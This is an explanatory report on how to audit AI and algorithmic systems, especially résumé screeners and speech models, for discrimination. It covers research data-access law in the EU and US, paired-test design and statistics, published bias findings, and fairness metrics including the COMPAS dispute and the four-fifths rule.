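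The EU's rules for researchers who study large online platforms address some of these problems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the operator of a secure environment must show that it gives researchers enough computing power for their project. The platform may not restrict standard analytical tools or impose its own rules on storing and deleting data, unless the regulator has written those limits into the request. The rules do less for secrecy of method than for computing power, because the operator must keep logs that allow checks on everything researchers do, and the regulator publishes a summary of each approved request, including the topic and the data.

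An environment run by someone other than the developer avoids some of the conflict of interest. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes one called CANDOR, in which users donate their own data and the research team controls the storage. Independent environments can also be slow, and *ReLEAF* (2026) reports waits of 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data. Auditors who must use a developer's environment can ask for a fixed minimum of computing time, a promise that nobody will read the logs before publication except to investigate a security breach, and an archived copy of the data and software for later researchers.

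### The European right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include discrimination. A hiring vendor like pymetrics is far too small to qualify, but LinkedIn is covered. So is ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

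Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data and to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator is usually Ireland's, because most of the platforms have their European base there. Guidance from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, titled *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven criteria, including affiliation to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

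The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a request stating what data to provide, how and by when. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Under the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically block access, though they may justify tighter safeguards. A platform that loses its objection has 5 working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can refuse. If the regulator agrees, mediation must start within 20 working days and finish within another 40. These steps alone can take 145 working days, or 29 weeks.

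The regulation mentions a wide range of data, including records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of experiments on users and information about moderation systems. It does not mention source code, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in Article 40 that either names or excludes it. Researchers must also describe the data they want, which is hard when they do not know what a platform keeps. Platforms have to publish data catalogues, which should help, but Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), based on a conference talk, that these are still superficial.

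By autumn 2026, the route for non-public data had not yet produced any. Applications opened in October 2025. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, counted almost 50 by May, and in September Bruns reported that regulators had approved none. One team applied for TikTok data on the opening day and was refused almost four months later. The application failed five of the seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), partly because it had not said enough about the team's independence and data security. Funding is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that funders often expect researchers to have data already, while researchers without funding struggle to complete the application process.

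Access to public data has been a legal right since 2023, but platforms have delayed or refused many requests, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one concerning researchers' access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). An audit with a deadline in the next year should not depend on Article 40 alone.

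### Testing without permission in the United States

An outside auditor in the United States has no comparable right to data and risks prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for unauthorised access to a computer. A website's operator can also sue the auditor for breaching its terms of service, which often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection.

The criminal risk to auditors has fallen. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later worked on the pymetrics audit, helped bring the case *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade, and in 2020 a federal court ruled in favour of discrimination research. The next year the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorised access when they enter off-limits parts of a computer, not when they misuse information they were entitled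 to see. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. An auditor who gets past a password or a technical block is in a much weaker legal position than one who reads public pages.

Auditors who collect data from a platform may still be liable for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can also stop an audit without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers.

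Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but the policy concerns security flaws, and a test for racial bias may not count. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, with an independent body to help decide who qualifies. The promise would remove much of the risk at companies that made it, but those with the most to hide probably would not. Also in 2024, US copyright officials refused to exempt research on bias in generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical locks. Auditors should therefore have a lawyer read the terms of service before testing starts, and should record why each breach of those terms was necessary.

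### The least access for each question

The table lists some common audit questions, the least access needed to answer each, and the main thing an auditor with only that access would have to take on trust.

| Audit question | Least access needed | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model receive race or sex as an input? | Source code and the list of inputs | The live system runs the same code |
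| Does the developer's own fairness check calculate correctly? | Code for the check and data to run it on | Staff use the check every time |
| Did the software recommend real men and women at similar rates? | Complete decision records, with each applicant's sex | Nobody removed or altered records |
| Would an applicant get a different result under another name? | Permission to submit queries, or an ordinary customer account | The auditor gets the same version as customers |
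| How large is the gap between groups on a chosen set of test cases? | Queries, ideally hundreds or more per group | The answers are genuine and the cases are realistic |
| Do men and women see different job advertisements? | Test accounts or volunteers' screens | The accounts or volunteers resemble ordinary users |
| Does a particular trait, such as a paid checkmark, change a post's rank? | Scores from the live ranking model with only that trait changed | The developer has not substituted other scores |
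| Is the developer returning the model's real answers? | The model's internal values, or preferably a copy to run | The internal values or the copy come from the live model |
| Which part of the system causes a known gap? | Code, live settings and logs together | The logs are complete |

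## Testing a system from outside

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has two main designs to choose from. With a labelled test set, the auditor collects inputs whose correct answers are known, such as photographs of people whose sex is on record, and compares the system's error rates between groups. With a paired test, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the auditor changes only a sign of group membership in the input and counts how often the output changes.

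The choice between a labelled set and pairs usually depends on whether a correct answer exists. Each word a speech recogniser transcribes is either right or wrong, so a labelled set works well. Nobody can say for certain which of 200 invented warehouse applicants deserve an interview, so an auditor of a résumé screener generally uses pairs.

### Labelled test sets

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In two of the face collections that researchers used at the time, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could do very badly on darker-skinned women and still score well overall.

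Buolamwini and Gebru built their own image set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because the parliaments had many women and the members' skin tones would cover both ends of the range. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, a medical scale of how skin responds to the sun, and the researchers put the three lighter types in one group and the three darker types in another. They inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. Women made up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

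| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women (first column) but only 6.3% overall, so the overall rate alone would not reveal the disparity. The test set contained about 270 of them, so each figure in that column has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, far too small to explain the gaps.

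Photograph quality was a more serious worry, since the African parliaments might simply have published worse portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within the South African parliament alone, and darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates. The portraits were also easier than most photographs, because the members were generally facing the camera in good light. The study is strong evidence of a gap between groups but a poor guide to how often the products would fail on a security camera. (Researchers later repeated the test on updated versions of the products.)

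Speech recognition can be tested in the same way. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) compared commercial speech recognisers on recordings of speakers from several ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest. The effects were largest for African American speakers in every system, and came mainly from pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* compared Siri and Google Assistant with human raters. The assistants' accuracy varied with a speaker's first language, but the human raters showed no such bias, which helps rule out the explanation that some speakers were just hard to understand.

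A labelled test set is reliable only if its labels are accurate. If the people who transcribe the recordings struggle with an unfamiliar accent, the audit will count their mistakes as the machine's.

### Preparing a paired test

Most of the work in a paired test comes before the first query. The steps below use a résumé screener as an example, but steps 1, 2, 6 and 7 also apply to labelled test sets.

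1. Choose the attribute and the sign that will carry it. An auditor interested in sex might use first names, pronouns or membership of a women's sports team, and these may give different results.
2. Collect realistic base inputs of varying quality. A screener that rejects almost everyone, or almost no one, has little room to show a preference. For an audit of language models as résumé screeners, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real American job postings and built the applicants around them.
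3. Pick many signs for each group, and ask people from outside the project what they infer from each one.
4. Make the pairs and change nothing else. Submit the two versions in separate sessions, so that the model cannot see that it is comparing them. If the model has to choose from a list, shuffle the list. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found audio models relatively robust to demographic factors but highly sensitive to the order of the options.
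5. Add controls. Some pairs should be identical, to show how often the answer changes for no reason. Others should contain a difference that ought to matter, such as a missing qualification, to show that the test can detect an effect at all. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) blames the mixed evidence on hiring bias partly on studies that skip this second check.
6. Decide on the smallest gap worth finding and calculate how many pairs that takes. If about 10% of pairs will get different answers, an auditor needs roughly 2,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs the chance is about even.
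7. Write down the measure, the statistical test, the threshold and the treatment of unusable answers, and lodge the plan somewhere that records the date.

An auditor who runs many tests may find apparent bias by chance. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias. With 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50% if the tests are independent and no model is biased. The researchers therefore also reported results at a stricter threshold (5% divided by 14, or about 0.36%), and two of the models that had seemed biased no longer did.

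Auditors also need a rule for unusable answers. Gao and colleagues dropped any response without a "yes" or a "no". That is harmless if such responses are rare or equally common for every group, but if a model declined to assess Black applicants more often than others, dropping its refusals would hide that bias.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés to an AI screener, with a man's name on one version and a woman's on the other. The screener advances both versions in 440 pairs and neither in 460. It advances only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 40. It therefore advances 500 men and 480 women, a gap of 2 percentage points, or (60 − 40)/1,000.

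McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It ignores the 900 pairs in which both versions got the same answer, because they carry no information about which name did better. If the name made no difference, each of the other 100 pairs would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 400/100 = 4.0

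A value at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the usual 5% threshold.

Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.057, just over the threshold. An auditor who chose between the formulas after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is more informative than either result. It runs from about 0.04 to 3.96 percentage points, so the screener's preference for men might be negligible or close to 4 points.

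The pairing makes the gap much easier to detect. If the auditor analysed the same results as if they came from 1,000 men and 1,000 unrelated women, the p-value would be about 0.37, and the gap would look like noise.

Women's impact ratio in this example is 480/500, or 0.96, so a screener can easily satisfy the four-fifths rule while still treating some applicants worse because of their names.

### Random answers and repeated queries

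Language models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same résumé may pass once and fail the next time. McNemar's test still works if the auditor takes one answer per version, since random changes are equally likely to favour either name. But if the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of identical résumés and 80 of them also split, most of the 100 split pairs would probably have split whatever the names, so the evidence of bias is the 60–40 imbalance rather than the number of splits.

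Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer each time. This removes most of the randomness, though commercial services can still give different answers to the same request. Answers can also still depend on arbitrary details of the request. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs (15%) when only the name changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points. Swapping one white name for another would show how many of the changes were related to race.

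An employer may also run its screener at a higher temperature, so a test at zero would examine a different process. Auditors do better to use the employer's settings and ask about each version several times. If the screener advances the man in 7 of 10 tries and the woman in 5 of 10, the difference for that pair is 0.2. The auditor averages these differences over all the pairs and tests the average with a paired t-test or a bootstrap, which recalculates the average on thousands of random resamples of the pairs.

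It is a mistake to count repeated runs as new pairs. If the 1,000 pairs above got the same answers on ten runs, an auditor who counted every run separately would have 600 splits one way and 400 the other, and McNemar's statistic would rise from 4 to 40. The evidence would look overwhelming, but the auditor would know nothing more about how the screener treats other résumés.

The variance of the average gap shows what repeats can achieve. With n pairs and k answers per version, it is

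(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variation in the true gap from one pair to another and W is the random noise in a single comparison. More repeats shrink only W, while more pairs shrink both terms. An auditor with a fixed number of queries should therefore spend most of them on new résumés and just enough on repeats to measure the noise.

Pairs that share material have the same problem to a lesser degree. Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each job posting, so they averaged the four differences and treated each of the 6,006 postings as one observation. Similarly, a test that uses 10,000 résumés but only five names per group has sampled only five names from each group.

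### Whom do language models favour in hiring?

Audits of language models as résumé screeners have produced conflicting results, even about which group benefits. In the largest of the recent audits described here, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers, dated from May 2023 to April 2026. Each model received a job posting's employer, title, location and date, and a candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The profiles came in pairs with the same education, work history, age and sex.

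The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names in 953 pairs and Black-sounding names in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant at the stricter threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

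*FAIRE* (2025) reached a different result on race, finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were biased against Asian and Black candidates' résumés. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models scored Black candidates higher than white candidates, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording of the job advertisement.

**Model version.** Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected it and later brought it close to zero. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. But the 2023 figure comes from a single model, and version cannot be the whole explanation, because some models got different results in different audits. Llama 3.3 70B had no significant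 racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test but marked down Black résumés in *FAIRE*. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test, but an earlier audit, JobFair, found it biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). The GPT-3.5 comparison is less exact than the Llama one because OpenAI released several models under the name GPT-3.5.

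The type of system matters too. In 2024 University of Washington researchers found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. These were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that résumés can be ranked by their similarity to a job description. They do not answer questions as chatbots do, and the training that teaches chatbots to avoid offence may not carry over to them. The 85% is the share of comparisons that favoured white-associated names, not the size of the gaps, so it is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' percentage points.

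The evidence for job context as an explanation is the most direct, because *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* changed the wording of the job advertisement and kept the models the same. With inclusive wording, Black candidates scored 8.45 on average and white candidates 7.16. With wording that hinted at exclusion, such as an emphasis on cultural fit, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, so the gap in favour of Black candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09.

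The exclusionary wording lowered Black candidates' scores by 2.20 points and white candidates' by 1.00. The paper describes the larger drop as a penalty, but Black candidates never scored below white candidates, so an auditor who reported only the drop would mislead readers about which group scored higher. The wording nearly erased the gap but did not reverse it, so it does not fully explain the results in *FAIRE*. Gao and colleagues' prompt had no job description, so it contained little wording that could affect their models' scores.

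A prompt that asks a yes-or-no question detects bias only when the bias changes the answer, whereas one that asks for a numerical score can reveal a small shift in any applicant's rating. Asking a model to compare applicants directly may also affect the result, as the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) indicates. The hiring audits used different prompt formats but also different models and résumés, so comparing them can't show how much the format affected their results.

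**Names and résumés.** *FAIRE* varied applicants' activities as well as their names, which signals race more strongly than a name alone but may also signal something else. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included a résumé with no name for comparison. Adding a name of any race or sex lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified résumé and raised one Claude model's score for a well-qualified one. A ChatGPT model raised its score for the underqualified résumé only when the name was Black-sounding, which an audit using only strong résumés would have missed. JobFair's results for men and women, however, barely changed when the researchers altered the résumés' content.

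Job context is therefore the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, and model version probably matters within a single design. Prompts and names are plausible causes but haven't been tested. An audit could separate the four by running the same models on every combination of several prompts, advertisements and sets of names. Until someone does this, it is too general to say that language models favour either Black or white applicants. An employer needs a test of its own model with its own prompt and advertisements.

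### Testing voices

Some software that assesses recorded interviews transcribes the speech and scores the text. An accent then affects the score mainly through transcription errors, which an auditor can measure with a labelled test set. Some newer models process the sound directly, and an auditor can run a paired test on these in which different voices read the same script.

*VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of real people. On a set of 24 speakers, accent changed the answers most when the models gave advice (8.25 on the study's index of shifts between groups) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models' ranking from most to least biased was similar on a second set of recordings with different accents and scripts (correlation 0.76). An auditor can therefore put some trust in a comparison between models even if the exact scores depend on the recordings.

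Pooling results from several models can hide a difference in one of them. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to judge how well speech models answered people with six English accents. In the pooled best-and-worst rankings, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. But one speech model, LFM2-Audio, scored an average of 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for Eastern European accents than for southern British ones. For another, Qwen3-Omni, the widest gap between accents was 0.14 points. The answers were about equally polite across accents, so checking only for rudeness would have revealed almost no difference.

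Changing only the accent in a recording is harder than changing only the name on a résumé, because two real speakers also differ in pitch, speed, mood and microphone. An accent audit needs at least as much preparation as the comparison of emotions in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which examined whether loudness, richness of content and emotional delivery affect models that rate speech. For that comparison, the same ten people read the same 20 sentences in four moods, and the researchers set every recording to the same loudness and cut the silence from both ends.

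Synthetic voices give the auditor more control, but the accents may be unconvincing. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), listeners agreed with the accent labels on ElevenLabs voices 100% of the time for American voices and 82% for British, but only 12% for Indian and 10% for African. A model that treated the "Indian" voice the same as the American one might still penalise real Indian speakers. Before the test, auditors should ask people who know each accent to identify the voices, and drop any voice whose accent these listeners don't recognise.

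### What else a name or an accent signals

A paired test shows the effect of what the auditor changed, and a name can indicate more than race or sex. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked Americans to guess people's race from their names. They were less likely to recognise names as Black if highly educated Black mothers tend to choose them, such as Jalen and Nia, than if the names are more common among children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. The names that signal race most clearly therefore tend to signal class as well.

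Names also go out of date. Bertrand and Mullainathan drew theirs from babies born in Massachusetts in the 1970s, and Gao and colleagues reused the list for entry-level jobs in 2026, when people born in that decade were around 50. The list is also a problem for testing language models, because the 2004 study is famous and the models' training data almost certainly includes discussions of it. A model might therefore respond more cautiously to "Lakisha" than to a less famous name.

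It makes little practical difference to an applicant named DaShawn whether the software rejected him for his race or for the class his name suggests. The distinction matters more to an auditor who wants to generalise to Black applicants named Michael. The auditor can estimate the two effects separately by using several names from each social background.

An accent likewise suggests where someone grew up, what language they spoke first and how much schooling they had. It also affects how able they seem. In *To hire or not to hire*, people, including non-native speakers, preferred candidates with standard accents because they judged them more competent. An employer might argue that accent can be relevant in a job that involves talking to customers. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (2025) has a good design for testing such arguments. The researchers revealed or masked workers' accents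 at random, asked employers to predict the workers' productivity in mathematics and verbal reasoning, and measured their actual productivity. An auditor of interview software could similarly check whether lower scores for accented speakers correspond to worse work.

### From invented inputs to real decisions

Even a careful paired test can miss important differences. *Invisible Filters* (2025) had language models assess 100 real interview transcripts from British job seekers and 100 from Indian ones. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every dimension, even after the researchers had removed identifying details. Changing the names within the Indian transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region did not significantly change the scores. A test of names alone would therefore have missed the gap between the two groups, which apparently arose from how the Indian candidates spoke. The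 gap does not prove unfair treatment, because the groups may also have differed in how well they answered, but it is a reason to test for more than the effect of names.

The system an auditor tests may also differ from the one that makes decisions. Gao and colleagues sent their own short prompt to general-purpose models and turned off reasoning in those that had it. A commercial product adds the vendor's instructions, the employer's criteria and a cut-off. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues recount, a federal judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers. A test of GPT-5.4-mini is not evidence for either side unless Workday's software uses that model in a similar way. An auditor can reduce the difference by testing through an ordinary customer account, with the employer's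 real job advertisements and résumés from volunteers who have recently applied for similar jobs.

Human recruiters could correct a biased AI recommendation, but they may not. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but followed the system's bias with them. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful. Still, an employer should not assume that a recruiter will undo a bias that an outside test has found.

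## Choosing and computing fairness metrics

An auditor who has a system's decisions must still choose how to measure unfairness in them. The same decisions can look fair by one metric and unfair by another, and sometimes no change to the system could satisfy both. Some metrics compare only how often the system selects people from each group, while others also compare its decisions with the facts, such as whether an applicant could do the job.

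### Comparing selection rates

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio using only counts of who applied and who advanced. The ratio can understate the disparity when a system selects almost everyone. If a screener advances 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the screener rejects women four times as often as men. An auditor of such a system should also report the rejection rates.

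The ratio also takes no account of chance. For that, auditors commonly use a two-sample z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics's recommendations:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the system were equally likely to select someone from either group, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the warehouse software that advanced 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, z is 2.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If it had advanced 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.6 but z would be only 0.9.

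A large z does not mean a large gap. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.8, almost the same as in the first example, although the impact ratio is 0.96. Auditors therefore need to report both the ratio and the test. (The z-test is for separate groups of people. Matched pairs need McNemar's test.)

### Comparing errors

If the auditor also knows which applicants were qualified, each decision falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a qualified applicant the system selected, and a false negative (FN) is a qualified applicant it rejected. A false positive (FP) is an unqualified applicant it selected, and a true negative (TN) is an unqualified applicant it rejected. Auditors calculate the metrics below for each group and compare the results.

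| Metric | Formula | What it shows | Whose true outcomes the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | How unequal selection is | Nobody's |
| Two-sample z-test | As above | Whether chance could explain the gap | Nobody's |
| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | How many qualified people get through | Everyone's |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | How many unqualified people get through | Everyone's |
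| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | How many of the selected people are qualified | Those of the people selected |
| Calibration | Share of people at each score who are qualified | Whether a score means the same for each group | Those of people at every score |

Calibration applies to systems that give scores. If a score of 0.7 is calibrated, about 70% of the people in each group who receive it are qualified. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are calibrated. If most of the men above the cut-off score 0.9 and most of the women score 0.6, a larger share of the selected men than of the selected women will be qualified.

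The last column of the table often determines which metrics an auditor can use. An employer normally learns how well people work only if it hires them. It may know how many of the recommended applicants did well, at least among those it hired, but it can't count the good workers the software rejected. To estimate a true positive rate, the auditor would also need outcomes for rejected applicants, perhaps from a period when the employer tried the software without acting on its recommendations.

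### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 250 are. The system selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 50 |
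| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 50 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 700 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 200/250 = 80% |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 200/250 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 = 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |

The system has the same true positive rate and precision for both groups. But an unqualified person from group A is three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified person from group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. The z-statistic for the difference in selection rates is 11.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

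The cause is the base rate, which is the share of each group that is qualified. Call it b. Out of n people, bn are qualified, and the system selects bn × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. Dividing this by the precision gives the total number of people selected, so

selection rate = b × TPR / precision

The false positives are the selected people who are not qualified. Dividing their number by the (1 − b)n unqualified people in the group gives

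false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same TPR and precision, only b differs between them in these formulas. The impact ratio is then the ratio of the base rates, here 0.25/0.5. The false positive rates are proportional to b/(1 − b), which is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B.

The designer could change the system to equalise something else. The next table shows how this would affect group B if group A's results stayed the same.

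| What the designer makes equal | Selected from B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and precision | 250 | 80% | 6.7% | 80% | 0.5 |
| True and false positive rates | 350 | 80% | 20% | 57% | 0.7 |
| Selection rate, with the best possible choices | 500 | 100% | 33% | 50% | 1.0 |

Better prediction removes only part of the conflict. A perfect system would make no errors, so both groups would have equal error rates and precision. But it would still select 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it would fail the four-fifths rule.

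If the groups are races or sexes, an employer in the US cannot lawfully fix the ratio by setting a lower cut-off for group B, because US law has forbidden such differences in employment test cut-offs since 1991.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

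Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures supported this. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica had compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe had compared precision.

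The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova used the formula above to show that, when base rates differ, a score with equal precision for both groups must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. Separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. Perfect prediction is an exception to both results, but no risk score comes close to it.

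The theorem explains only part of the gap. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal true positive rates for both races, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white ones. Northpointe could not have made every metric equal, but that does not show it chose the right compromise.

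Which metric matters more depends on how a court uses the score. A judge deciding how much weight to give a high score needs to know its precision. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who stays in jail because of the score but would not have reoffended. In hiring, a false positive gives an applicant an undeserved chance, and the more serious error is usually the false negative.

The dispute was also about arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference in offending, and the error carries over to every metric that relies on them.

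### The four-fifths rule

The 80% figure in the four-fifths rule came from a California state panel in the early 1970s. Dan Biddle, a consultant on employment testing, describes it as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law.

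Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under federal guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The four-fifths rule is very unreliable when few people apply. If an unbiased screener gives 20 men and 20 women each a 50% chance of advancing, one sex's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen.

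A significance test helps, but an auditor who tests many jobs will still get false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants and found it in 17.6%, requiring a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the findings. The share fell to 10.6%, the figure they emphasise. For Hispanic applicants it fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so an audit without the correction would have reported mostly false alarms for that group.

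### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

The law on disparate impact in employment comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

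Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio is evidence only for the first step.

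In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 required all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, including Title VII. Its stated reason is that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing (Federal Register, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists a proposal to remove the standard from federal housing rules.

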